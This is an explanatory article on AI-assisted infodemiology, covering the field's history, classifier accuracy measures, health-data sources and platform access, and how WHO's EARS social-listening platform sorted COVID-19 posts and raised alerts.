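# AI-assisted infodemiology: monitoring and countering health misinformation in COVID-19 and later outbreaks

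## What infodemiology is and how AI entered it

Infodemiology is the study of how health information and misinformation spread and what determines that spread. The name combines "information" and "epidemiology" because the field studies claims much as epidemiologists study disease. An infodemiologist might count posts that call the measles vaccine a poison and ask who picks up the claim and why. Researchers and health agencies often do this work around outbreaks, when the public wants answers sooner than anyone can check them. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, software has taken over a growing share of the work.

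An *infodemic* is an excess of information, both accurate and false, during a health emergency. Zielinski (2021), in *Infodemics and infodemiology*, argued that an excess of mostly correct information raises the same problem, since somebody still has to sort it and it can take a long time to learn which parts are true.

*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. *Disinformation* is false or misleading information spread to deceive. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Addressing mpox misinformation*, uses *misinformation* more narrowly, for unintentional falsehood. According to Zielinski, a person who believes a fabricated story and passes it on is spreading misinformation that began as disinformation. The broader definition of misinformation suits anyone who works from the text of posts, because the text seldom shows why its author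 wrote it.

*Social listening* is the systematic collection and analysis of what people say, ask and worry about, online and offline. It covers honest questions as well as rumours. It may help an agency find an *information void*, a common question about which little reliable information is available.

### Where the field came from

Worry about bad medical advice online is nearly as old as the web. Around 2000, Gunther Eysenbach, a health informatics researcher, was leading European projects that tried to attach machine-readable labels to health websites, recording what others thought of each source for both people and programs to use. The web's size and rate of change were obvious obstacles. In a short 2002 editorial, Eysenbach proposed infodemiology as a new discipline, "the study of the determinants and distribution of health information and misinformation" (quoted in Mackey, Baur and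 Eysenbach, 2022, *Advancing Infodemiology in a Digital Intensive Era*). Eysenbach knew that "misinformation" was hard to define, and so framed the task as finding gaps between the best evidence and what most people do or believe.

The companion word, "infodemic", came from a *Washington Post* article on the SARS outbreak, *When the Buzz Bites Back* (Rothkopf, 2003), which used it for a few facts mixed with fear, speculation and rumour and relayed around the world by modern technology. One of the article's examples is vinegar, which people in Guangdong bought as a disinfectant because of rumours, while officials refused to acknowledge the outbreak. In some places a bottle that normally cost 50 cents sold for as much as $18. Rothkopf's firm had followed the outbreak through local Chinese media and sent clients an analysis in February 2003, a practice now called social listening. Eysenbach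 later claimed to have coined "infodemic", and Zielinski traces it to a 2009 paper, but Rothkopf's article appeared six years before that paper.

Eysenbach first studied the supply of information, meaning what people publish, and in 2006 added demand, meaning what they search for. Google did not share its search data, so he bought an advertisement that appeared beside flu-related searches and used its statistics instead. Searches rose about a week before visits to doctors did. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Eysenbach, 2009) combined supply and demand in one framework. It defined infodemiology more broadly, as the science of the distribution and determinants of information in an electronic medium or a population, with the aim of informing public health and policy, and used a separate word, "infoveillance", for its use in surveillance. Eysenbach also described a hypothetical system that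 would continuously monitor internet postings, sort them by topic with language software and track how the numbers change. He thought detecting misinformation automatically would be harder but possible.

In an early test of infodemiology, Eysenbach and a graduate student, Cynthia Chew, analysed the content of tweets about the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. They estimated that 4.5% contained misinformation.

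On 2 February 2020, when there were 14,557 confirmed cases of the new coronavirus worldwide, WHO wrote in its *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) that a "massive 'infodemic'" had accompanied the outbreak. Two weeks later its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the Munich Security Conference that "we're not just fighting an epidemic; we're fighting an infodemic". WHO later defined infodemiology as the science of managing infodemics. Mackey and colleagues reasonably object that the field is wider, since it includes studies that predict flu from search queries, which do not involve managing an infodemic.

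In June 2020, *How to Fight an Infodemic* (Eysenbach, 2020) set out four "pillars" of infodemic management. Knowledge has to pass accurately from scientists to policymakers, journalists and the public, and Eysenbach suspected that information most often turns into misinformation at this step. Each of those groups needs its own filtering and fact-checking. Readers need to be able to find and judge health information online. The whole exchange also needs continuous monitoring, to detect outbreaks of misinformation the way surveillance detects outbreaks of disease. Eysenbach also returned to the labels of twenty years earlier and noted that language software could now generate many of them automatically.

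### Why agencies turned to software

Zielinski reduces an infodemic to two primary features, volume and velocity. Both were evident in the scientific literature alone. The server medRxiv, where researchers post medical papers before peer review, received 586 papers in the last 15 weeks of 2019 and 2,572 in the first 15 weeks of 2020. Zielinski quotes an estimate that by November 2020 a new paper on COVID-19 was appearing every three minutes. The volume makes good material hard to find, and the velocity leaves little time to judge any of the material or to refute a rumour before people act on it. Ishizumi and colleagues list methanol poisoning and lower vaccine uptake among the reported harms.

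Social media is larger still. In February 2020 WHO had staff working around the clock to identify and answer the most common rumours. It then hired an analytics company that, according to WHO's *Immunizing the public against misinformation*, used machine learning to review 1.6 million social media items each week. At ten seconds per item, one person could read 14,400 items in a 40-hour week, so reading all 1.6 million would take about 111 people working without a pause.

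Tim Nguyen of WHO gave timing as a second reason. He said countering a rumour is "only responding or mitigating when it's too late". An agency that notices people asking about a vaccine's side effects can publish an answer before a false one takes hold, but only if it sees the questions within days.

*When Infodemic Meets Epidemic* (Asaad, Khaouja and colleagues, 2025) reviews 242 studies of social media in epidemics. Its studies on monitoring outbreaks span the decade from 2010, while those it selected on misinformation date from 2015, 2019, 2020 and 2021. Automated work on health misinformation was therefore still new when COVID-19 arrived, and much of the work from that period was done in a hurry. Later, in 2022, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control added infodemiology to the core competencies it expects of infectious disease epidemiologists, according to *Establishing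 Infodemic Management in Germany*, a 2023 paper on the monitoring system at the country's national public health institute.

### One false claim from start to finish

Suppose people start claiming during a vaccination campaign that the vaccine causes infertility. To deal with the claim, an agency has to collect and sort what people are saying, judge whether the claim is true, measure how widely it has spread, and respond.

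Collection means gathering public posts, news comments and search queries, and ideally also the questions people ask nurses and telephone helplines. The information people post (supply) can differ from the information they look for (demand). For example, a thousand posts claiming that a vaccine causes infertility and ten thousand searches for "vaccine fertility" would suggest that people are more worried than convinced.

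The crudest way to sort this material is to search for posts containing both "vaccine" and "infertile". This search misses "my cousin can't conceive since the jab" and returns a doctor's post explaining that the vaccine doesn't cause infertility. Eysenbach's framework separates counting keywords from counting concepts for this reason. Counting concepts requires at least a list of synonyms, and preferably a method that takes meaning into account.

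A *classifier* is a program that attempts this by assigning each text to one of several categories, here perhaps "claims infertility", "asks about fertility" and "other". People first read some thousands of posts and label each with the right category. These labelled posts are the *training data*. The program starts with poor guesses and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. This is how it learns which words and combinations of words go with which category. It then sorts posts that nobody has read. McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler (2024) call this supervised learning in *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, a primer for public health staff. A spam filter is an everyday example. WHO's EARS platform sorted online conversation about COVID-19 by topic in this general way.

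The method works best with plenty of labelled examples, but a new rumour has none. Clustering is one way around this. A program groups similar posts without labels, and a person then identifies what each group is about. This can reveal a *narrative*, a storyline that many posts share, before anyone has thought to look for it.

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can read, classify and write text. During training it typically predicts the next piece of a text repeatedly, and so learns the statistical patterns of the language and much of what people have written about vaccines. An analyst sorting posts can describe a category in a sentence ("posts asserting that the vaccine makes people infertile, but not posts denying it") and have the model apply it immediately. The analyst still needs some posts labelled by people, though hundreds may be enough,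 to measure how often the model is wrong.

Correctly labelling a post "claims infertility" doesn't establish whether the claim is false, which requires evidence. Eysenbach points out that judging accuracy usually requires a clinical guideline or systematic review to compare against, and that early in a pandemic "facts" are only the best evidence at the time, as the changing advice on masks showed. If a vaccine is a month old, the accurate verdict on infertility may be "nothing suggests it" and not yet "false". A program that can only label claims "true" or "false" can't record that difference.

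Eysenbach borrowed two terms from epidemiology to measure a claim's reach. Its *prevalence* is the number of posts that contain it, and its *incidence* is the number of new ones that appear in a given time. Raw counts can mislead when the total number of posts grows, so he also proposed ratios. Suppose the infertility claim appears in 2,000 of 100,000 vaccine posts one week and in 3,000 of 200,000 the next. The count rises by half, but the claim's share falls from 2% to 1.5%. Neither figure measures how many people saw the posts or believed them.

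Depending on these findings, the agency might publish a plain answer about fertility, brief midwives, ask a platform to attach a label, warn people about the claim before they encounter it (which researchers call *prebunking*), or leave a small rumour alone. The same counts can later serve as a rough check on whether the response worked. Eysenbach suggested that a successful campaign should shift the ratio of anti-vaccination to pro-vaccination posts, and that this shift may predict vaccination rates.

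### Precision, recall and F1

Every automated step makes mistakes, and researchers throughout the field use three measures of them. Suppose careful human readers find the infertility claim in 160 of 10,000 posts about the vaccine. The program flags 100 posts, of which 80 contain the claim and 20 do not.

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that the program was right to flag. Here it is 80 out of 100, or 80%, so the flags are fairly trustworthy. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the items the program should have flagged that it did flag. Here it is 80 out of 160, or 50%, so the program misses half of them.

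The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.62

The ordinary average would be 65%. The harmonic mean is closer to the weaker figure, and it falls further below the ordinary average as the two figures move apart. This matters because either figure alone is easy to inflate; a program that flags every post, for example, has perfect recall.

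Most classifiers score each post and flag those above a threshold, which the operator can change. The second row below gives hypothetical results for the same posts with a lower threshold.

| Setting | Flagged | Rightly flagged | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Lower threshold | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
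| Flag everything | 10,000 | 160 | 9,840 | 0 | 1.6% | 100% | 3% |

Accuracy, the share of all posts the program handles correctly, is of little use here because a program that never flags anything scores 98.4%, close to the 99% scored at the original threshold. *Specificity*, the share of harmless posts left unflagged, has a similar weakness when false claims are rare. Lowering the threshold quadruples the false alarms but only reduces specificity from 99.8% to 99.2%.

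The errors also distort estimates of reach. The program flagged 100 posts, but 160 posts actually made the claim. An analyst can correct the count by multiplying it by the program's known precision and dividing by its known recall (100 × 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 160), but the correction fails if people start wording the claim differently and recall drops without anyone noticing.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but users often should not. The lower threshold has the better F1, and it is probably the better setting for an agency whose analysts read every flagged post before acting, since checking 80 false alarms takes them about an hour. But a platform that deletes flagged posts automatically would remove 80 harmless posts instead of 20, perhaps including some from doctors explaining that the vaccine does not cause infertility.

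## What is collected, and whose voices are missing

An agency can measure a classifier's recall only on posts it has collected, so the figure does not account for fears that people voice only at a clinic or on a radio phone-in. WHO and UNICEF's *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023), a manual for health agencies, recommends more than five regular data sources, at least three of them covering the population in question.

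### Search queries

People ask search engines questions they would not ask in public, so search data is a good guide to what worries them. The usual tool is Google Trends, a free website that charts a search term's relative popularity across times and places. It doesn't show how many searches were made or why. A search for "vaccine infertility" could come from a frightened patient, a convinced opponent of vaccines or a journalist.

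Google Flu Trends is the best-known warning about reading too much into such data. Google built it to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, using only searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) official figures typically arrived two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance, or because they peak in the same season as flu. The engineers had to throw out searches about high school basketball, a winter sport. The system then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the flu season, and Google revised the system that year.

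The revised version erred in the other direction, overestimating the true level of flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's, and between August 2011 and September 2013 it was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause than the most common explanation, which was that alarming news coverage had sent healthy people to Google. One season's panic can't account for two years of errors. In June 2011 the company reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes probably increased flu searches even when flu itself had not increased. Searches for flu treatments tracked the errors closely, which supports this explanation. Outsiders could not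 rerun the system to check, because Google never published the 45 terms.

A forecast based only on past CDC figures and the time of year had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining that forecast with the search data cut the error to less than half of Google's, so the searches contained useful information.

Counts of searches for a rumour can mislead. If a search engine starts suggesting "vaccine infertility" to everyone who types "vaccine", the count will rise even if people are no more worried than before. Search data also misses questions that people now ask chatbots instead.

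### Posts, video and comments

Public posts show what people tell one another, in their own words and often within minutes. Researchers usually obtain them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. X (formerly Twitter) was the most used platform in the epidemic studies that Asaad and colleagues reviewed, followed by China's Weibo, and Twitter supplied 93% of the data in WHO's EARS platform. Twitter posts are convenient to study because they are short, public and mostly text, but the people who write them may not be typical of the wider population.

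Posts also overrepresent the most active users. *Proposing a Conceptual Framework* (Tsao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 10% of Twitter users write 90% of the content, and suggests using likes and shares to infer what the quieter majority thinks. This helps somewhat, but people also share posts to mock them, and these counts miss people who read without reacting.

Video is harder to sort than text. Someone can claim in a clip that a vaccine causes infertility and caption it "please watch", so a program has to transcribe the speech and read any words on screen to find the claim. White, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Informing social media analysis for public health*, surveyed 417 people who had analysed social media for public health. Of those who answered a question about comparing text with images or video, 32% did this, 24% wanted to but lacked the tools, and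 34% wanted to but didn't know how. The survey closed in February 2023, and software for transcribing speech and interpreting images has improved a good deal since.

Comments under news articles show how readers react to a particular report. Analysts can copy them from the page or ask the publisher for them, but moderators have already removed some, and many outlets no longer allow comments. Asaad and colleagues left online forums and traditional media out of their review, so its conclusions may not apply to those sources.

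### Private messages, radio, hotlines and surveys

Closed messaging groups are the hardest source to observe. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which means the company can't give researchers the text. Analysts depend on what members pass on, for example by forwarding a suspicious message to a fact-checker's tip line. A forwarded message shows that a rumour exists, often in its exact wording, but not how many people received it. Groups whose members all believe a rumour have little reason to report it.

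Radio matters most where few people are online, and monitoring of the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo included it. Phone-in programmes carry questions from people who may never write a post. Somebody has to record and transcribe the broadcasts, by hand or with speech recognition, which works poorly in many smaller languages. Producers also choose which callers go on air.

Hotline logs record questions that people cared enough about to call in. WHO and UNICEF treat national hotline logs as more reliable than question-and-answer posts on a discussion site. In the manual's example, an agency receives an anonymised spreadsheet of calls once a month, which is slow for an outbreak. Operators may also file a new rumour under a broad category such as "vaccine, other", which can hide it. The logs leave out people who don't know the number and many who distrust the ministry behind it.

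Surveys can be designed to reach people who have said nothing in public. A telephone survey that dials numbers at random gives almost everyone with a phone some chance of selection, whereas an online poll open to anyone attracts whoever is interested. But surveys take time, they cover only the questions asked, and respondents may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Community feedback, which includes public meetings, field reports and rumour logs kept by health workers, is better at turning up something unexpected, but it tends to come from few people. WHO and UNICEF still consider small samples valuable when they come from underrepresented communities.

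Agreement between very different sources is stronger evidence than a large volume of data from one source. The manual gives the example of a survey of knowledge and attitudes, a national poll and parents' comments on Instagram all indicating that caregivers see measles as less of a risk than polio or whooping cough. In White and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 88% agreed that combining social media data with other sources is important, but 31% did not do it, most often because they lacked the staff.

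### How platforms restricted access

Agencies can run their own hotlines and surveys, but they depend on platforms for posts and video, and platforms have reduced access. Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*). According to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), X's "Pro" interface costs $5,000 a month. Many health agencies can't afford that. The top criterion for choosing a tool among White and colleagues' respondents was "cheap or free to use".

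Researchers can now apply to use Meta's Content Library. Programs can query it only inside a controlled online environment. For a long time researchers could get full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much of what users see is missing from these tools. They ran one fake account on Instagram during the 2024 US election and another on TikTok during the 2025 German election, recorded every post the platforms recommended, more than 4,000 in all, and then looked for the same posts through the official research tools. TikTok's tool returned around 75% of the TikTok posts. On Instagram, 49% of the posts came from accounts below the old minimum for inclusion, 25,000 followers, but only about 2.5% came from accounts below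 the present minimum of 100, so the finding that researchers miss half of what Instagram recommends is out of date. Two accounts set up to follow politics can't establish how much health content is missing.

Neither tool returns live streams or Stories (Instagram posts that disappear after a day), because they are gone by the time the data arrives. A new TikTok video can take 48 hours to appear, and its view count can be up to ten days out of date. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable within weeks, and between 32.5% and 42% of those had passed 100,000 plays. When a platform deletes false health claims, it also deletes evidence of how far they spread. An analyst who then finds fewer false claims can't tell whether people have stopped making them or moderators are removing them faster.

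The tools also leave out much of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, a browser received 236 data fields, while the research API supplied 100. Judging by their names, the missing fields include fact-checking notes and limits on a post's reach, so researchers often can't tell whether the platform acted on a false claim. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) documents other omissions that TikTok does not explain, including videos from at least 1% of creators and almost 10,000 advertisements.

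### What researchers and health agencies can obtain in 2026

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires some data access by law. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which means they have more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

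The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Under paragraph 12, researchers ask a platform directly for public data, which it should supply in real time where technically possible. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, which includes harm to public health. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, such as a platform's internal flags on suspect posts. Researchers using this route must also belong to a research organisation and make their results free to the public. They apply to a national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to respond.

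The Commission has begun to enforce the duty to share public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. X had been steering rejected applicants towards its paid service, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has until January 2027 to give eligible researchers free access and to change its terms so that these researchers may *scrape* public posts (copy them automatically from the website). Bekavac and Palmieri caution that X could still block scrapers by technical means, and that it has not defined the "appropriate volumes of data" it promises.

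Nobody appears to have obtained non-public data yet. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of independence from commercial interests, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May. The researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that they had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026). Even without these obstacles, the procedure's 80 working days, or 16 weeks, would be too slow for an outbreak.

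It is unclear how much of this helps health agencies, which the Commission's FAQs do not mention. A public health institute that conducts research could plausibly qualify for public data. But daily monitoring to guide a vaccination campaign may not count as research into systemic risks, and a health ministry would struggle to qualify as a research organisation. The law also offers little to agencies outside the EU. Researchers can be based anywhere, but the risk they study must arise in the EU, so an African health ministry can't use Article 40 to investigate rumours about an outbreak at home.

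At the end of 2026, an approved researcher can probably retrieve most of the ordinary posts that Instagram and TikTok recommend, after some delay and within quotas. Meta's quota is 1,000 queries a week, which the comments on a few viral posts could use up. Free access to X should follow. A health agency that doesn't qualify can pay X or a commercial monitoring company, or make do with Google Trends, statistics from its own web pages, hotlines and surveys. Britain may eventually add another route, since a 2025 law allows the government to set up researcher access. Boutopoulou describes a proposal for an independent body that would obtain data from platforms on researchers' behalf. The proposal would also clarify the rules on scraping and make it easier for people to donate their own data.

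### Who is missing

Even complete access to every platform would give a distorted picture of a population, partly because it is hard to tell which country people are in. According to Tsao and colleagues, from under 1% to about 4% of tweets carry an explicit location, and profile details may be missing or invented. Yet about two-thirds of White and colleagues' respondents filtered their data by country. For most posts, the software has to infer the country from other clues, but a post in French about a vaccine could come from Paris, Montreal or Kinshasa.

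In the same survey, 61% of respondents who named a language worked in English. Only four worked in Swahili and three in Hindi, though the two languages have hundreds of millions of speakers between them. The survey was itself in English, which probably exaggerates the imbalance toward English. Even so, four people working in Swahili is very few, given that Africa was the most common regional focus, at 30% of those who named one.

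Gender and age also affect who appears in the data. Women in many poorer countries are less likely than men to own a phone, and a woman who shares one with her family may not use it to ask about fertility. Some platforms have few older users. TikTok leaves users under 18 out of its research data, which limits its use for an agency that wants to know what teenagers think of the HPV vaccine. People with no internet connection are missing from online sources, and those who can only afford a little mobile data may read messages but never watch or post a video.

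### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Analysts can correct part of this imbalance by *reweighting*, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

In an imaginary town of 10,000 adults, half are under 40. During a vaccination campaign, 1,000 of the adults post about the vaccine, and 800 of those who post are under 40. An analyst counts each person once, however often they post, and records who is worried about infertility.

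| Age group | Adults | People who post | Worried posters | Weight | Worried posters after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5,000 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 50 |
| 40 and over | 5,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | | 200 (20%) |

The unweighted figure of 14% is too low for a town with this mix of ages, because the older group is more worried and posts less. Reweighting raises it to 20%. But each older poster now counts four times as much as a younger one, so a few unusual people can move the result, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted people. The analyst also needs to know every poster's age, which profiles often omit.

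The 20% is right for the whole town only if the people who post are about as worried as people of the same age who don't. The posts provide no way to test this. If 40% of the 9,000 silent adults are worried, that is 3,600 people, and adding the 140 worried posters brings the true figure for the town to 37.4%. If only 10% are worried, the true figure is 10.4%. The posts and the reweighted estimate are the same in both cases. Dividing the posters more finely, by gender or district, doesn't solve the problem, because people who never post aren't in the sample, and weighting them would require dividing by zero.

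The analyst has to ask some of the adults who haven't posted. If a random telephone survey reaches 100 of them and 40 are worried, the estimate for the town becomes 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 40% = 37.4%. The margin of error is wide, at about nine percentage points, but the survey still rules out both 10.4% and the reweighted 20%.

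## Sorting posts by topic and raising alerts

An agency that has collected more posts than its staff can read needs to know what people are talking about and which topics are growing. WHO built EARS (Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening) for this purpose, using technology from Citibeats, a company in Barcelona. EARS launched in December 2020 with 20 countries and four languages, and later covered 30 countries and nine languages. Its public dashboard was free. WHO gives the example of a health ministry official who notices a few posts about unproven COVID-19 cures and wants to know whether such posts are becoming more common.

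EARS had collected 215 million posts by February 2022, according to White, Gombert and colleagues (2023) in *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)*. Their breakdown by country covers 202 million of these posts, 93% of which came from Twitter. Most of the others came from forums, blogs, news comments and public Facebook pages. EARS left out retweets so that the most viral accounts would not dominate. It therefore measured how many posts people wrote about a topic, and would barely have registered a rumour that spread mainly through retweets.

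Public health and social media experts drew up the list, which had five main topics (the cause of the virus, the illness, treatment, interventions, and information, including misinformation) and 41 categories, such as "Immunity", "Modes of Transmission" and "Pandemic Fatigue". EARS sorted posts by topic, not by whether they were true. A post claiming that the vaccine causes infertility and a doctor's post denying it could fall into the same category and would add equally to its count.

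### From keywords to categories

Training an ordinary classifier for 41 categories in nine languages would have required a very large number of labelled posts. EARS needed only a list of keywords for each category, which the team wrote in English and adapted to the other eight languages. The program then used *measure propagation* to spread labels from posts containing the keywords to similar posts without them.

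Suppose there are only two categories, vaccination (keyword "vaccine") and testing (keyword "swab"), and five posts:

- A: "Vaccine done, arm sore"
- B: "My arm is so sore after that jab"
- C: "Queue at the jab clinic"
- D: "Another queue for a swab"
- E: "What a goal!"

The keywords put A in vaccination and D in testing. The program then links posts that use similar words. In this simplified version, a link's strength is the number of meaningful words the two posts share. A and B share "arm" and "sore", so their link has a strength of 2. B and C share "jab", and C and D share "queue", so those links each have a strength of 1. E has no links.

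B and C each start with a 50% probability of being about vaccination. In every round, each takes the average of its neighbours' probabilities, weighted by link strength. For B, the first round gives (2 × 100% + 1 × 50%) ÷ 3 = 83%.

| Round | B: probability of vaccination | C: probability of vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 42% |
| 3 | 81% | 38% |
| Settled | 80% | 40% |

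The program puts B under vaccination, although a search for "vaccine" would have missed it. It wrongly puts C under testing and discards E as noise. Adding "jab" to the vaccination keywords would correct C, and the EARS team regularly reviewed uncategorised posts to find missing keywords. EARS followed the same principle but used a more complicated calculation than an average, working out similarity from how words occur together across the posts.

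EARS gave each post at most one category, so a post about both a vaccine and a test could not count towards both. It categorised 74 million posts, or 34% of the total, and discarded the rest. (WHO's figure of 86 million posts "analyzed" by October 2022 probably counts only categorised ones.) Some of the discarded posts contained only hashtags, but White and colleagues acknowledge that most posts identified as being about COVID-19 went uncategorised. Posts about a new rumour are especially likely to be discarded if people express it in words that aren't on any keyword list.

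### The gender and question filters

EARS also estimated what type of author had written each post. One filter separated individuals from institutions, and institutions produced almost half of the discussion in Mexico in 2021. Another filter used clues such as name and profile description to infer whether an individual was a man or a woman, the only two gender categories it had.

White and colleagues checked the gender filter against surveys of social media use. In Britain, the filter attributed 60.7% of posts to men, who made up 60.1% of users in the surveys. In Mexico, the figures were 65% and 61.1%. This is weak evidence that the filter worked, because men's share of posts need not match their share of users, and a program that mislabelled as many men as women could still get men's overall share right.

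A third filter looked for questions, which can point to an information void. It used a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is much smaller than today's LLMs. The filter had to exclude rhetorical questions, advertisements, headlines and questions that the post itself answered, so looking for question marks would not have been enough. White and colleagues report no precision or recall for the gender or question filters.

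### How accurate was the sorting?

To test the sorting by topic, reviewers labelled 3,888 English and Spanish posts by hand. This may be the number for each language rather than the total, given the reported averages of 87 English and 81 Spanish posts per category. The English posts came from Britain, India and Kenya, and the Spanish ones from Colombia, Mexico and Spain. White and colleagues compared EARS with a search that used the same keywords.

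| Language | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | EARS | 67.5% | 81.6% | 73.9% |
| English | Keyword search | 51.5% | 74.8% | 61.0% |
| Spanish | EARS | 45.3% | 64.8% | 53.3% |
| Spanish | Keyword search | 35.8% | 62.4% | 45.5% |

EARS did better than the keyword search on every measure, mostly because it put fewer posts under the wrong topic. One person wrote that they rarely test themselves and that a workmate had told them to take a test for a sore throat and earache. The keyword search filed this under "Testing", while EARS correctly filed it under symptoms. EARS also correctly chose "Faith" for a post linking the word "corona" to 666 and the Antichrist.

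In Spanish, more than half of the posts that EARS put in a category did not belong there, and its recall was only 2.4 percentage points higher than the keyword search's. The results may be poor because the team first wrote the keywords in English. White and colleagues did not test the other seven languages, which include Arabic and Thai. The comparison also does not show that EARS would beat an experienced analyst, who could refine a search by excluding words that cause false matches.

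### When a topic triggers an alert

EARS compared the number of posts in each category with its recent average. White and colleagues call the relative change "velocity":

velocity = (this week's volume − four-week mean) ÷ four-week mean

The platform raised an alert when a category's velocity reached 15%. For example, if a category averaged 1,000 posts a week over the previous four weeks and receives 1,200 this week, its velocity is (1,200 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 20%, which triggers an alert. The team based the threshold on analysts' experience and chose the four-week period after trying longer and shorter ones.

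The formula detects sudden growth but not high volume. If the category receives 1,200 posts again the following week, the four-week mean rises to 1,050 and velocity is only 14%, so there is no second alert even though people are talking about the topic as much as before. A topic growing by only 5% a week has a velocity of about 13%, so it could double in 14 or 15 weeks without an alert. But two unusually quiet weeks over Christmas can lower the mean so much that an ordinary week in January triggers an alert.

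Because the formula uses raw counts, a week with more COVID-19 posts overall can also set off alerts in many categories at once. Dividing each category's count by the total, as Eysenbach proposed, would avoid this.

Sorting errors make the alerts less sensitive. At the Spanish precision of 45%, about 450 of 1,000 posts in a category belong there. If the number of wrongly assigned posts stays level, the correctly assigned ones have to rise by a third before the total rises by 15%. At the English precision, a rise of 22% is enough.

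### How often alerts fired

Alerts were common. White and colleagues list 40 alerts for "Immunity" in Britain and 39 for "Youth" in Mexico over about 65 weeks, from December 2020 to February 2022. They describe these as numbers of weeks, but each total adds men's and women's alerts together, so a week in which both groups' posts surged counts twice. "Immunity" had 21 alerts among men and 19 among women, which could have fallen in anywhere from 21 to 40 different weeks.

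The British average was 26.7 alerts per category, again adding men's and women's alerts together. Across 41 categories and 65 weeks, this comes to 17 alerts a week. Even if men's and women's alerts always coincided, about eight categories would have had one in a typical week. That is a manageable number to investigate, but it doesn't narrow down the categories much.

In countries with less data, chance alone could cause many alerts. EARS collected 185,019 posts from the Democratic Republic of Congo, or about 2,800 a week. If a third of these could be categorised and were spread evenly, each category would receive about 24 a week, and 28 posts would be enough for an alert. Random variation would produce a rise that large in about a quarter of weeks. On the same assumptions, a British category would receive about 3,700 posts a week, so chance would hardly ever raise the count by 15%. The British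 alerts must mostly reflect real changes in what people posted, though not necessarily changes that mattered to health.

Filtering by gender and by question reduces the counts further. In Britain, questions about "Faith" triggered 17 alerts among women and eight among men, which White and colleagues interpret as greater concern among women. Another possible explanation is that women asked fewer questions about faith, so their counts fluctuated more.

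The validation covered the sorting of posts but not the alerts. White and colleagues say the system helped analysts spot concerns about vaccine side effects and restrictions on movement, but they don't report how many alerts led to anything useful or how many important rumours the system missed. The 15% threshold therefore remains a rule of thumb.

*An Adaptive Digital Intelligence System to Support Infodemic Management* (White, Cabalero and colleagues, 2023) reports that WHO added a separate set of 21 vaccine categories and put a summary of rising narratives on the main page because users wanted more detail and faster analysis. Finer categories help an analyst see what has changed, but each contains fewer posts, which makes false alerts more likely.

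### What happened to EARS

EARS "had to be discontinued from January 2024", according to *The role of the (in)accessibility of social media data for infodemic management* (Wehrli, Irrgang and colleagues, 2024), which gives no reason. The loss of affordable Twitter data in 2023 may have contributed, since much of EARS's material came from Twitter.

WHO does not appear to have replaced EARS with another free, public dashboard of what people are saying. Its EIOS system is still in use, but it is used to detect signs of disease. *ACHS Webinar 2025 Slides* (Morgan, 2025) outlines a planned extension that would come closer to social listening by converting radio broadcasts to text and feeding them into the system.

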